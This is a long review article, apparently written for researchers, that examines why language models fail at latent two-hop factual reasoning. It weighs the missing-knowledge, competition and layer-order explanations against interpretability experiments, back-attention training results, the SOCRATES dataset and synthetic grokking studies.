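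Biran and colleagues recorded whether any attention update at the last token of each run scored the model's output highest, which allows a rough check. If late attention often delivers the winning wrong answer, this should happen more often in failures than in successes. It did in Llama 3 8B (25% of failures against 10% of successes) and both Pythia models. But it happened less often in both Llama 2 models, including the 7B model that Yu and colleagues studied (15% against 26%), and there was no difference in Llama 3 70B. The check is imperfect because many of the wrong answers weren't bridge entities and the questions used a different word order. Still, it gives no reason to think that late attention causes most failures in every model.

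This is why Yu and colleagues only partly agree with "hopping too late". They agree that timing matters, since by layer 28 the model has passed the layers that would normally enrich its representation of Maria. But they think the late layers do carry out the step to Leopold, just too weakly to make him the model's answer.

This makes competition hard to separate from a milder form of the missing-knowledge hypothesis. If the earlier layers had been able to enrich Maria, Leopold's score might have exceeded hers. The same error could therefore come from too much support for Maria or too little for Leopold.

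*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) speculates about why both might happen together. A model has to use the bridge entity as the output of one lookup and then as the input to another. A representation that gives "Maria" a high score as the next word may be a poor input for looking up her husband. Writing out her name would solve this problem. The same idea would explain how Li and colleagues could call the bridge entity too weak in runs where the model went on to output it. The bridge entity may be too weak in the middle layers to start the second hop, but strong enough by the end to be the answer.

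### Why word order matters

Yu and colleagues put the source entity before the relations, while Biran and colleagues put it after them. This order changes what information is available to the model at each word.

| Word | Earlier information in "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is" | Earlier information in "Mozart's mother's spouse is" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mozart" | Both relations | Neither relation |
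| "mother" | "spouse" | Mozart |
| "spouse" | Neither Mozart nor "mother" | Mozart and "mother" |
| "is" | Everything | Everything |

When the relations come first, the model has already read both when it reaches "Mozart". It can start combining Mozart with "mother" there, in fairly low layers, and the state doesn't have to settle on Maria as a finished answer. When Mozart comes first, the model can't begin the second hop until it reaches "spouse". By then, it has already built a state at "mother" that suits a single-hop question and favours Maria.

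Yu and colleagues write that models answer the second form less accurately for this reason. The bridge entity's 42.4% share may therefore be higher than it would be for questions like those in "Hopping Too Late". But competition doesn't depend entirely on this order. The questions from Li and colleagues put the relations first, and the model still stopped at the bridge entity in more than a third of the failures they sampled.

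The order that Yu and colleagues chose does have an advantage for researchers. No information about "spouse" can reach "Mozart" or "mother", so the model can only look up Maria's husband at "spouse" or later. In the other order, the second lookup could begin at "Mozart", where it would be hard to distinguish from the first.

### What back attention adds

If Maria becomes available too late, it should help to send her back to an earlier layer. Yu and colleagues designed back attention to do this. The model first processes the whole question as usual. A lower layer then reads from the higher layers' saved states, adds what it finds to its own input, and the model runs again from there. The added term is

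$$B = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_s W_Q\,(h_t W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

where $h_s$ holds the states of the lower layer, $h_t$ holds those of the higher layers, $d'$ is a scaling constant, and the four matrices $W$ are new parameters. Ordinary attention has the same form but takes both sets of states from one layer.

Back attention resembles back-patching, except that training determines which states are sent back, and information can move from one word to another on the way. It is also related to looped transformers. Yu and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1.8 times as much computation per token.

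Back attention was first tested in tiny transformers trained from scratch to add two or three numbers below 100. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy and a two-layer model 92.5%. A one-layer model with back attention reached 93.8%, with only 57% as many parameters as the two-layer model. At least for addition, access to later states can make up for a missing layer.

The researchers then added the back attention mechanism to layer 6 of five existing models from 2023 and 2024 and trained it on five sets of questions. The table gives accuracy before and after on two of these sets, the two-hop questions and a set of arithmetic word problems called MultiArith.

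| Model | Two-hop, before | Two-hop, after | Word problems, before | Word problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% | 21.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% | 15.0% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9% | 34.6% | 82.8% | 87.9% |

Two-hop accuracy rose by at least 30 percentage points in every model, but it isn't clear how much of this came from back attention's design. The "before" models had no training on the task and no examples in the prompt. Training could have taught them how to phrase an answer, which relations to expect and which answers were common. A fair control would give another model the same training and the same number of new parameters, but those parameters would take input only from the usual layer. Yu and colleagues report no such control, and they don't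 say how they divided the 3,484 two-hop questions between training and testing.

The closest thing to a control is an arithmetic experiment on the original Llama 7B. The researchers froze the model's own parameters and trained back attention at one layer at a time. Accuracy on sums of three numbers rose from 67.1% to a peak of 93.2% with back attention at layer 6, then declined steadily when it was added at higher layers. Because the training was similar each time, this is some evidence that it matters where the late states enter, although the task was addition rather than recalling facts.

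On the Mozart question, the trained model worked roughly as its designers intended. At the last word, layer 6 drew mainly on the output of layers 27 to 30 at "mother". But this result fits the missing-knowledge hypothesis as well as it fits competition. If the representation of Maria is fed back into layer 6, the early layers can supply facts about her that the late layers lack, or they can strengthen "Leopold" enough to overtake "Maria".

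### Do late layers overwrite right answers?

In a more extreme version of the explanation, the right answer scores higher than the wrong one in the middle layers, and the late layers then lower its score. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a clear case of this in text classification. They gave models examples with deliberately wrong labels, such as "sport" for a vegetable, followed by a new item to classify. They used the logit lens to read the model's top-scoring label after each layer.

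Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the prompt's examples were right or wrong. After a "critical layer", between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for nearly all the tasks, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on the misleading prompts from 37.4% to 47.7%. Switching off only the late attention heads raised it to 47.6%, while switching off only the late MLPs raised it to 38.0%. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the gain was less than one percentage point.

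As in the Mozart case, late attention in Halawi and colleagues' experiments brings in a wrong answer from earlier in the text. But they put the wrong answers into the prompt, whereas in a two-hop question the model has to generate the competing wrong answer itself. Their tasks also don't require the model to combine two facts.

Biran and colleagues detected the right answer in earlier layers than the wrong one, but this gap seems to come from using two tools that detect answers at different depths, rather than from overwriting. In Llama 2 7B's failures, Patchscopes first found the right answer around layer 17.5 on average, while the MLPs first promoted the wrong output around layer 26. The gap was almost the same in successful runs, at layers 16.2 and 25.2, where both measurements concern the right answer.

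Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for right answers that a model encodes but doesn't output. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly from 2024, on PopQA, a set of questions about single facts. They counted a failure as "readable" if the middle layers favoured the first token of the right answer over the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers to the same kind of question. With the logit lens, 23% to 42% of failures were readable. With a trained classifier, 27% to 31% were, but a classifier trained on randomly assigned labels still gave 10% to 15%, so some of these readings are probably due to chance.

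They then edited the final state to see why the right answer didn't rank first. Raising its support to the level typical of the model's successes put its first token on top in 83% to 92% of failures, while lowering the leading rival to its typical level did so in only 3% to 8%. The right answer's own support therefore seems to have been too weak on these questions. The rival may matter more in the smaller Qwen3 models from 2025, where raising the right answer alone worked in 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 85% at 14 billion.

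The first edit's high success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to make the edit. They say the edit doesn't identify the original cause of the error. Even with the right first token in place, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct. Single facts may also be a poor guide to cases like the Mozart question, where one wrong answer, Maria, has a special advantage. A question about someone's birthplace can have many plausible wrong answers.

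Another of their experiments bears more directly on overwriting. They found 18 to 45 cases per model in which the model answered a question correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, so it did have the fact. They copied the state entering the last quarter of the network from the successful run into the failed one. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. The late layers usually kept the answer once they received a good state, so most of the failures must have started earlier.

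Copying only what the late MLPs had added in the successful run worked in 50% to 90% of cases. Late layers can therefore contribute fact-specific support. But they had computed that support from a good state, so the result doesn't show what they could do with a poor one.

*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) also gives little support to the idea that a leading answer gets overwritten. It tracked four models as they answered short factual questions and found only a weak trace of the answer in the first half to two thirds of the network. The answer then appeared at one particular layer. In near misses, the right answer already ranked second at that layer, rather than leading there and being overtaken later.

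The tests that come closest to measuring competition in multi-hop questions give mixed results. In the failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the target was often no easier to decode than the bridge. The target may have narrowly lost, but the result also fits their explanation, which is weak recall.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports failures in two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, that look even less like competition. Some of its questions require a model to recall two numbers and add them. When the models failed, the two numbers could still be clearly decoded, but their sum could not. The models seem not to have done the addition, so there would have been no right answer for a wrong one to outweigh. But the decoding method isn't sensitive enough to settle this, since it recovered the sum in at most 54% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 46% of Kimi K2's. A model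 could also fail to add numbers for different reasons than it fails to recall whom Mozart's mother married.

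## Do models really work through the two facts in order?

The missing-knowledge hypothesis assumes that a model first identifies John Lennon and then looks up his wife. If the model gets to "Yoko Ono" some other way, or never starts to identify Lennon, its failures can't be explained by identifying him too late. Experiments support this order for some two-hop questions, but the evidence varies a lot with the type of question. In longer chains, the answer can become readable before the first bridge entity does.

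### Testing each hop separately

In the earlier of their two papers on the subject, Yang and colleagues tested each hop separately in three Llama 2 models from 2023. They used 45,595 questions of 52 types, including the one about the "Superstition" singer's mother.

The first-hop test was the logit-lens comparison between "Superstition" and "Thriller" described earlier. A question passed if Stevie Wonder's score was higher with "Superstition" than with "Thriller". A second version of the test replaced "singer" with a different relation instead of changing the song, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". A model that ignored the description would pass half the time.

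The second test asked whether the model uses Wonder to answer the question. If $x$ is the state at the end of the song title and $R(x)$ is Wonder's score there, the researchers nudged the state in the direction that raises his score fastest:

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha \nabla_x R(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the nudge. A question passed if a tiny nudge made the model's predictions more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Because the test compares predictions with each other, a question could pass even if the model didn't know who Wonder's mother was. A model with random weights passed half the time.

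The table shows the share of questions that passed each test, at the layer where that share was highest.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it. This fits the idea that the second hop is harder, but it doesn't show why. The late layers may lack the fact, or they may have it and not respond to the bridge.

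Llama 2 7B passed both tests on 46% of questions when the comparison was with another song, and on 38% when it was with another relation. Yang and colleagues compare these figures with the 25% expected by chance. But if 71% of questions pass one test and 64% pass the other, as in the song comparison, about 45% should pass both even if the results are independent. The same calculation for the relation comparison gives 40%. These estimates are rough because the shares peak at different layers, but passing one test doesn't seem to make a question much more likely to pass the other.

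The second test also works best at a surprisingly late layer. In Llama 2 7B, whose layers run from 0 to 31, the share of passes peaks when the researchers nudge the state after layer 30. Only the last layer can then carry the effect to the end of the question, so the model has little chance to look up Wonder's mother. The test counts the direction of the change and not its size, so many of these passes may reflect tiny effects.

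The averages hide large differences between types of question. In Llama 2 70B, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests more than 64% of the time when the comparison changed the source entity. Questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its capital did so in all three models. Yang and colleagues reasonably think their figures may understate how often models combine facts, because they tested only one narrow route, one layer at a time. But neither test measures whether the bridge entity appears before the target, so the results support a link between the bridge and the answer but are only indirect evidence that models work through the facts in order.

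### Keeping shortcuts out

A question can pass both tests even if the model has a shortcut to the answer. In their later paper, Yang and colleagues therefore built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions designed to leave as few shortcuts as possible.

They started with about 100,000 questions from Wikidata that combine well-known facts people rarely write about together. One might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year a certain musician was born. The document search described earlier, which covered every recorded name of the source and target, reduced the set to about 32,000. They then removed more questions, including many about years, to get the final set.

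A model can sometimes guess the bridge entity from a name. The University of Washington, for example, is easy to place in the United States, so a question about its country's anthem hardly requires the first hop. The researchers therefore asked two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either was right.

For each model, they also applied Biran and colleagues' deletion filter and excluded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity first.

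On a similar set of questions without these precautions, the models' success rate was about three times as high. The researchers also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap, and found that for 85% of them, the source and target appeared together in at least one document in a single collection of training text. A model may not have learned anything from one shared document, but a correct answer to such a question is poor evidence that the model made two hops.

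The strongest evidence that models can combine facts without a shortcut comes from OLMo 7B, a 2024 model whose developers published its training data in training order. This let Yang and colleagues check the training sequences and test 557 versions of the model saved during training. They found 110 usable questions for which OLMo learned each fact at some point and the source and target never appeared together in the training sequences. OLMo answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts.

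One of the 12 questions asks for the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. OLMo learned that the university is in the Philippines and that the country's anthem is "Lupang Hinirang" before it began to answer the combined question. Thirteen successes are too few to say how common this is. They also show only the order in which the model learned to answer the questions, which needn't match the order in which its layers use the facts.

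### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on SOCRATES. The best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, correctly combined 8.4% and 7.6%, respectively, of the pairs of facts they could recall. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning.

Success depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 82.6% of the time and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, they succeeded 6.7% and 5.7% of the time. The overall success rates are low because SOCRATES has 6,975 questions with a year as the bridge and only 166 with a country.

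A general shortage of facts in the late layers can't by itself explain the gap between country and year questions. Both kinds of question pass through the same layers, and the figures include only questions where the model has both facts. If the late layers lacked facts more or less at random, accuracy should drop on both kinds. To explain the gap, the late layers would have to hold the needed fact for more than four fifths of the country questions but fewer than a tenth of the year questions.

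A defender of the hypothesis could reply that this is what we should expect. Texts mention countries and their anthems very often, so a model may store those facts in many layers, including late ones, but store the winner of a particular year's Nobel Prize only once, in an early layer. This is possible, especially since Hochman and colleagues found backup routes for many facts. But it requires the further assumption that facts about countries have late copies more often than facts about years, which nobody has shown.

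The defender could also say that models identify countries earlier than years. The late layers might then be equally poor at both kinds of fact, but the country questions would rarely need those layers. The two groups would differ in when the first hop finishes.

Some evidence points to a difference in the first hop. Yang and colleagues ran Patchscopes on Mistral 7B v0.3, another 2024 model, and recovered the bridge entity more often for countries than for years. They replaced the "Syria" example in the usual Patchscopes prompt with the video game StarCraft, so the prompt wouldn't steer the model towards naming a country. But this test covered only one small model, and a year may be harder to read out of a hidden state than a country's name. A name can also hint at a country even when two older models fail to guess the country, but rarely at an exact year of birth.

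The country and year questions also differ in their second hop. Of the 166 country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem, while 5,118 of the year questions ask who won a Nobel Prize or the Masters golf tournament. This difference may partly explain the gap. The number of possible bridges probably doesn't, since there have been fewer Nobel years than there are countries.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models may have seen facts about countries combined more often during training, but call this an untested hypothesis. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a related failure in models that learned facts about 100,000 individuals. For a held-out group of individuals, the models almost always failed to give the birthday of someone's friend, even when they could name the friend and knew that friend's birthday. This result makes exposure a plausible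 explanation, but the paper doesn't test whether exposure accounts for the difference between countries and years.

The year questions also show that telling a model to work in steps isn't enough. When Yang and colleagues instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work out the bridge entity internally and use it without writing it down, it succeeded only 6.1% of the time. When it could write out its reasoning, 96% of its remaining failures came from writing the wrong bridge entity, so it rarely failed after writing the right one. The missing-knowledge hypothesis predicts this pattern, but so does any explanation in which the unwritten bridge entity is missing, weakly represented or worked out too late.

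### When the answer appears before the bridge

In "Layer-Order Inversion", Liu and colleagues challenge the assumed order more directly. They tested GPT-J (2021) and Llama 3 8B (2024) on questions that chain two, three or four facts. A four-fact version of the running example would be "The capital of the birth country of the spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model would have to go from Lennon to Yoko Ono, then to Japan, then to Tokyo.

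If the model works through these facts in order, Lennon should become readable at "Imagine" in an earlier layer than Tokyo does at "is". Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on questions the model answered correctly to find the first layer where the intermediate entity, such as Lennon, and the answer each appeared. They call cases where the answer appears first layer-order inversion. The table gives the average layers before and after they kept only the 10% of Patchscopes outputs most similar to each question.

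| Model | Hops | First bridge at source, unfiltered | Answer at last token, unfiltered | First bridge at source, filtered | Answer at last token, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 |
| | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 |
| | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 | 9.52 |
| | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 | 6.54 |
| | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 | 11.57 |

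The averages are reversed only for four-hop questions in Llama 3. For two-hop questions, the answer appears at least four layers after the bridge in both models, which is consistent with the pathway Biran and colleagues described. The result therefore limits how far that pathway extends, but doesn't refute it for two-hop questions, which are the ones the missing-knowledge hypothesis is about.

The order is less consistent in individual questions than in the averages. Liu and colleagues also checked Llama 3 for inversions question by question, using only questions where Patchscopes had found both entities. The answer came first in 37% of these two-hop questions, 46% of the three-hop questions and 70% of the four-hop questions. Their claim that two-hop questions show no inversion therefore holds only for the averages.

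These counts are hard to interpret because Patchscopes produces accidental matches in early layers. The measure records the *earliest* layer with a match, so an accidental match in layer 2 is recorded instead of a genuine one in layer 12. If both readings were pure noise of the same kind, the answer would come first about half the time.

A share of 70% needs explaining, but it could still be an accident if the answers are easier to match by chance than the bridges. In the example above, a random continuation is much more likely to mention Tokyo than John Lennon. At the last token of Llama 3's four-hop questions, the entities appear in the reverse of the expected order: the answer at layer 4.2, the third bridge at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. This could mean that the model recalls the end of the chain early, but we might see the same pattern if longer chains tend to run from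 obscure names to common ones.

The filters help but don't settle the question. A stricter filter that removed the least relevant 90% of outputs across the whole dataset nearly eliminated the four-hop gap in Llama 3, with the bridge at layer 5.93 and the answer at 5.76. Even a genuine match can make the answer appear too early, because the layers after the insertion could turn a rough mixture of "Imagine", "spouse" and "capital" into Tokyo.

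Other recent studies support the usual order for two-hop questions. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model trained on a controlled task strongly represented the bridge entity by layer 5, and the target's probability started rising only after that. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) reports that successful two-hop answers in several languages depend on attention heads that carry an already identified bridge entity to the end of the question.

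### Broad recall and later selection

Liu and colleagues attribute the early answers to shallow MLPs recalling related facts broadly and deeper attention layers selecting among them. The recall happens at each token, so the words "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse" in the question can start to shift the state at "is" towards Yoko Ono, even if Lennon isn't yet readable.

They describe the probability of the answer as a sum over different routes. For a two-hop question, the main terms are

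$$P(e_3) \approx P(\text{steps})\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, r_1)\,P(e_3 \mid e_2, r_2) + P(\text{direct})\,P(e_3 \mid \text{direct})$$

where $P(\text{steps})$ and $P(\text{direct})$ are the weights of the step-by-step and direct routes. The paper's full version adds a term for all other routes. Liu and colleagues don't estimate these weights, so the equation describes the idea and doesn't provide evidence for it.

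Longer questions might depend more on direct recall. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a two-step chain succeeds 64% of the time and a four-step chain only 41%. Direct recall doesn't have to weaken at the same rate, so it could produce a larger share of the correct answers to long questions.

To test whether early recall affects the answer, Liu and colleagues ran each question normally but replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a run where they had added noise to the source entity. The more the right answer's probability dropped, the more that activation mattered. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than replacing those at the source entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. They call this early information an "intuition-like signal".

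In Llama 3, the same replacements had much weaker effects at the last tokens than at the source entity. This is awkward for the paper's account, because Llama 3 is the model with inverted averages. The answer is readable unusually early, yet the model seems to make little use of it there. In GPT-J, early recall clearly matters, but the answer still becomes readable after the first bridge. The experiment supports the idea that models can use early associations at the end of a question, but it doesn't show that layer-order inversion reveals them.

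Liu and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. This is better evidence against a strict sequence, since a model that had to identify Lennon before it could find Ono should fail once that first fact is gone. The earlier work doesn't show how often models answer without using the first fact when both are available.

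They attribute failures to weak recall and weak extraction, an explanation that relies on the same account. For further evidence, they compared the hidden states in multi-hop questions with those in the matching single-hop questions. Successful runs resembled the single-hop runs more than failed ones did, and the difference was larger for facts later in the chain. The model may therefore fail to recall a fact in a multi-hop question even if it recalls that fact easily when asked for it alone.

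If this is right, the main problem is in the early layers at "is", not in the late layers as the missing-knowledge hypothesis claims. The late layers would fail because they had too little to select from. But similarity between states doesn't establish a cause, and a missing lookup in the late layers could also make failed runs look less like single-hop ones. Both models are small by current standards, and GPT-J got only 42 four-hop questions right, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

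### Stepwise and direct answers

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied the same question by comparing types of task. They tested models on 18 two-step tasks, including factual recall, arithmetic and translation. In one, the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. In another, it had to give the birth year of a film's director.

Researchers used the logit lens to look for the intermediate value in examples that Llama 3 3B, a 2024 model, answered correctly. For the 12 tasks with enough correct answers, they scored each example by the reciprocal of the intermediate value's best rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1. In 82% of examples, the score was either at least 0.5 or below 0.1. The model therefore seemed to either compute the intermediate value clearly or answer without it.

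Whether the intermediate answer appeared before the final one depended strongly on the task. The opposite of the English word was almost always visible before its Spanish translation, but the director almost never appeared before the birth year. Results could also differ between similar tasks. In the arithmetic tasks, whether an intermediate number appeared depended partly on whether the model had to add 10 or 100 before doubling.

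Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model answers directly when it can get from the input to the answer by roughly the same shift every time:

$$\text{output vector of } g(f(x)) \approx \text{input vector of } x + t$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the two steps, and $t$ is a vector that stays the same for every example of a task. They estimated $t$ from 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better a single shift worked, the less visible the intermediate value was. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in Llama 3 3B, and the average across the other models was similar. The figure fell to 30% when they looked for the intermediate value with a version of Patchscopes, so the strength of the relationship depends on the tool used to detect that value.

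They also tested whether the model uses the intermediate value. They took the state where a word's opposite was most visible in the German version of the task and inserted it into a run of the Spanish version with a different word. This made the Spanish word for the inserted opposite more likely. The German run didn't require that Spanish word, so the model probably translated the opposite after the patch. This avoids a weakness of Yao and colleagues' swaps, where the inserted state might already have contained the answer. But the German answer also became more likely, so the state carried more than the opposite. The effects were smaller for facts about companies, and one arithmetic patch seemed mainly to copy the other run's answer.

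These results may exaggerate how often models answer ordinary two-hop questions directly. Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't want to push the model towards working in steps, so most of their prompts showed ten pairs of inputs and answers, such as films and years, and left the model to infer the relations. A question that names both relations, such as one about "the spouse of the performer", may make a stepwise answer more likely. The logit lens also checks only the first token of a director's name, so it may miss other forms in which the model represents the director.

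If a model answers directly, its success doesn't show whether the late layers can perform a second hop. But direct answers don't seem to explain most failures. Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate value accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at the tasks separately, the intermediate value was often visible even when the model answered wrongly, so in those runs it had apparently completed the first step and still failed. The value looked clearer in correct answers when they combined all the tasks, but they attribute this mainly to the different mix of tasks among correct and wrong answers.

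## What happens when researchers control where and how facts are learned?

Developers rarely publish a model's full training data, so researchers usually can't tell whether anything in that data would have led the model to store a particular fact in its late layers. When researchers train a model themselves, they can choose which facts appear only on their own and which the model must also combine with others. Small transformers trained this way fail much as the missing-knowledge hypothesis predicts. But when researchers trained second-hop facts into the later layers of a pretrained model, it still couldn't combine them with other new facts.

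### Facts the model never had to combine

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained 8-layer transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 random facts, for 40,000 in total. Each entity or relation was a single token. In this format, the fact that Lennon performed *Imagine* would be "Imagine performer Lennon", and the two-hop question about the performer's spouse would be "Imagine performer spouse". The model has to produce the answer at "spouse".

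All 40,000 facts appeared on their own in training. The 38,000 practised facts also appeared as parts of two-hop examples, but the 2,000 isolated facts did not.

With about seven two-hop examples per practised fact, the model got over 99% of its training examples right after 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it had answered at most 9.2% of new combinations of practised facts correctly. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps, and larger models did no better.

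Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens and swapped hidden states between runs to see how the trained model answers. By layer 5, the state at the first relation ("performer") encodes the bridge entity, and the state at the second relation ("spouse") encodes that relation. The layers above combine the two to produce the target, so this small model retrieves the facts in order.

They attribute the failures to where the facts are stored. The lower layers hold every fact, because single-hop questions require them there. The upper layers need their own copy of the second fact to do the second hop. Training rewards the model for making that copy only if the fact appears as a second hop, so the isolated facts are never copied. This is the clearest form of the missing-knowledge hypothesis, and unlike Biran and colleagues' version, it explains why late layers would hold some facts and not others.

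Three further results support this explanation. First, Wang and colleagues found that layer 5 also encoded the bridge entity and the second relation on the questions the model failed, so both reach the layers that need them. Second, the model succeeded with isolated facts on a different task, comparing an attribute of two entities, such as their ages. The lower layers can look up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only have to compare them. Third, when the researchers made the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four, the model began to answer questions built from isolated facts, though it learned to do so much more slowly.

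But Wang and colleagues didn't directly test whether the upper layers lacked copies of the facts. They inferred this from how the model works and from its failures, which would look the same if the upper layers held the facts but couldn't retrieve them.

### Only the second fact needs practice

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated this experiment with a network of the same size and the same number of facts. The training data included 273,600 two-hop examples, all built from practised facts. Wang and colleagues had tested questions in which both facts were practised or both were isolated. The new study also tested questions that combined one practised fact with one isolated fact, following a design from Ye and colleagues (2025).

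The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary transformer and of a looped version, which runs the same four layers twice. The last column is for a looped model trained on Wikidata facts written in natural language.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary | Looped | Looped, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
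| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

The ordinary model fails exactly when it has never used the second fact as a second hop. It can answer "Imagine performer spouse" even if it has seen the performer of *Imagine* only as a separate fact, as long as other two-hop examples required Lennon's spouse. If it has seen Lennon's spouse only as a separate fact, two-hop examples that use the performer of *Imagine* don't help. According to Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Ye and colleagues found the same asymmetry.

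The researchers used patching to find out why an isolated first fact is usually enough. They took a two-hop question that the model had learned to answer and replaced the state representing the bridge entity after layer 5 with one from a different fact with the same answer. For example, they might take Lennon's state from "In-His-Own-Write author" and put it into the *Imagine* question. If the model still answers "Ono", the upper layers can use either version of Lennon.

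Early in training, this rarely worked. It began to work with states from practised facts at about the time the model learned to answer new combinations of those facts. Later it also began to work with states from isolated facts, and the model's accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact rose at the same time. As a check, the researchers replaced the state with random noise, and accuracy dropped. So the model gradually learns to represent Lennon in much the same way whichever fact led to him, and the upper layers can then use that representation.

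The trouble must therefore lie in the second hop. To study it, the researchers asked how much work the upper layers do on a single fact. They looked for one matrix $W$ that would turn the state after layer $\ell$ into the final state:

$$h^{L} \approx W h^{\ell}$$

For single-hop questions, this kind of matrix worked almost perfectly from layer 5 onwards, because the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into the form needed for output. It worked much less well at layer 5 for two-hop questions, because the model still had to combine the bridge with the second relation.

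Blocking attention led to the same conclusion. On single-hop questions, the model needed to attend to the entity's name in the lower layers, and blocking attention only in layers 6 to 8 made little difference. On two-hop questions, blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to almost zero, while blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect.

### Absent or unusable?

The researchers conclude that the failures don't come from missing knowledge. They think the upper layers have learned to output answers that the lower layers have already found, but two-hop questions require the upper layers to find an answer themselves.

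The paper's evidence fits the missing-knowledge hypothesis better than this conclusion suggests, because the hypothesis is only about the layers that perform the second hop. If layers 6 to 8 never learned to get from Lennon and "spouse" to Ono, they lack the fact even though the lower layers hold it. Neither of the paper's two repairs shows whether the upper layers lacked the fact or held it but couldn't retrieve it.

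For the first repair, the researchers gave layers 6 to 8 extra training on the isolated facts. They presented each fact as a pair of hidden states, one for the entity and one for the relation, collected from two-hop examples the model had learned. After 7,750 more steps (the original training took 3.5 million), accuracy had risen substantially on both groups of failing questions. The extra training may have taught these layers to use facts they already had. It could equally have added missing facts, because it included the facts that the questions required.

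The second repair, looping, lets a model reuse its knowledge by making a second pass through the weights that found the single facts in the first. It also changes how the model represents the bridge. In the looped model, the bridge's state after layer 5 was very similar to the state that the entity's own name produces after layer 1 (a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction). In the ordinary model, the similarity was about zero. Because looping both supplies the fact and puts the bridge into a familiar form, its success doesn't show which of the two the ordinary model needed.

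An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the upper layers the extra training on only half of the isolated facts, then testing questions that require the other half. If the upper layers already store the facts and only need to learn how to read hidden states, accuracy should improve on those questions too. Only questions that require the trained half should improve if the facts are absent. The researchers trained on all the isolated facts, so their result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

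Their other results make it more likely that the fact is absent from the upper layers, at least in this small network. Each entity has 20 facts leading from it, and on average 19 of them are practised. The upper layers can therefore use a representation of Lennon to find his birthplace or his band, but not his spouse if that fact is isolated. If Lennon's representation were the problem, the other relations should fail too. The simplest explanation is that the upper layers have a link for each practised fact and none for the isolated one.

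An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this. Alongside the usual training, the researchers trained the top four layers directly on all 40,000 facts, feeding the input vectors for the entity and relation into layer 5. Accuracy on questions with a practised first fact and an isolated second fact rose from almost zero to nearly 100%, as we should expect if the upper layers had lacked those facts.

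However, accuracy was still only about 4% when both facts were isolated, and it fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first was isolated. The near-perfect result shows that the upper layers now held the second facts, but they could rarely use them when the first fact was isolated. The researchers think the two kinds of training interfered with each other. When they trained the two halves of the network separately, the two figures rose to 15% and 25%, respectively. Depending on its training, the same network can therefore lack a fact or have it but fail to use it.

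### Changing the examples instead of the network

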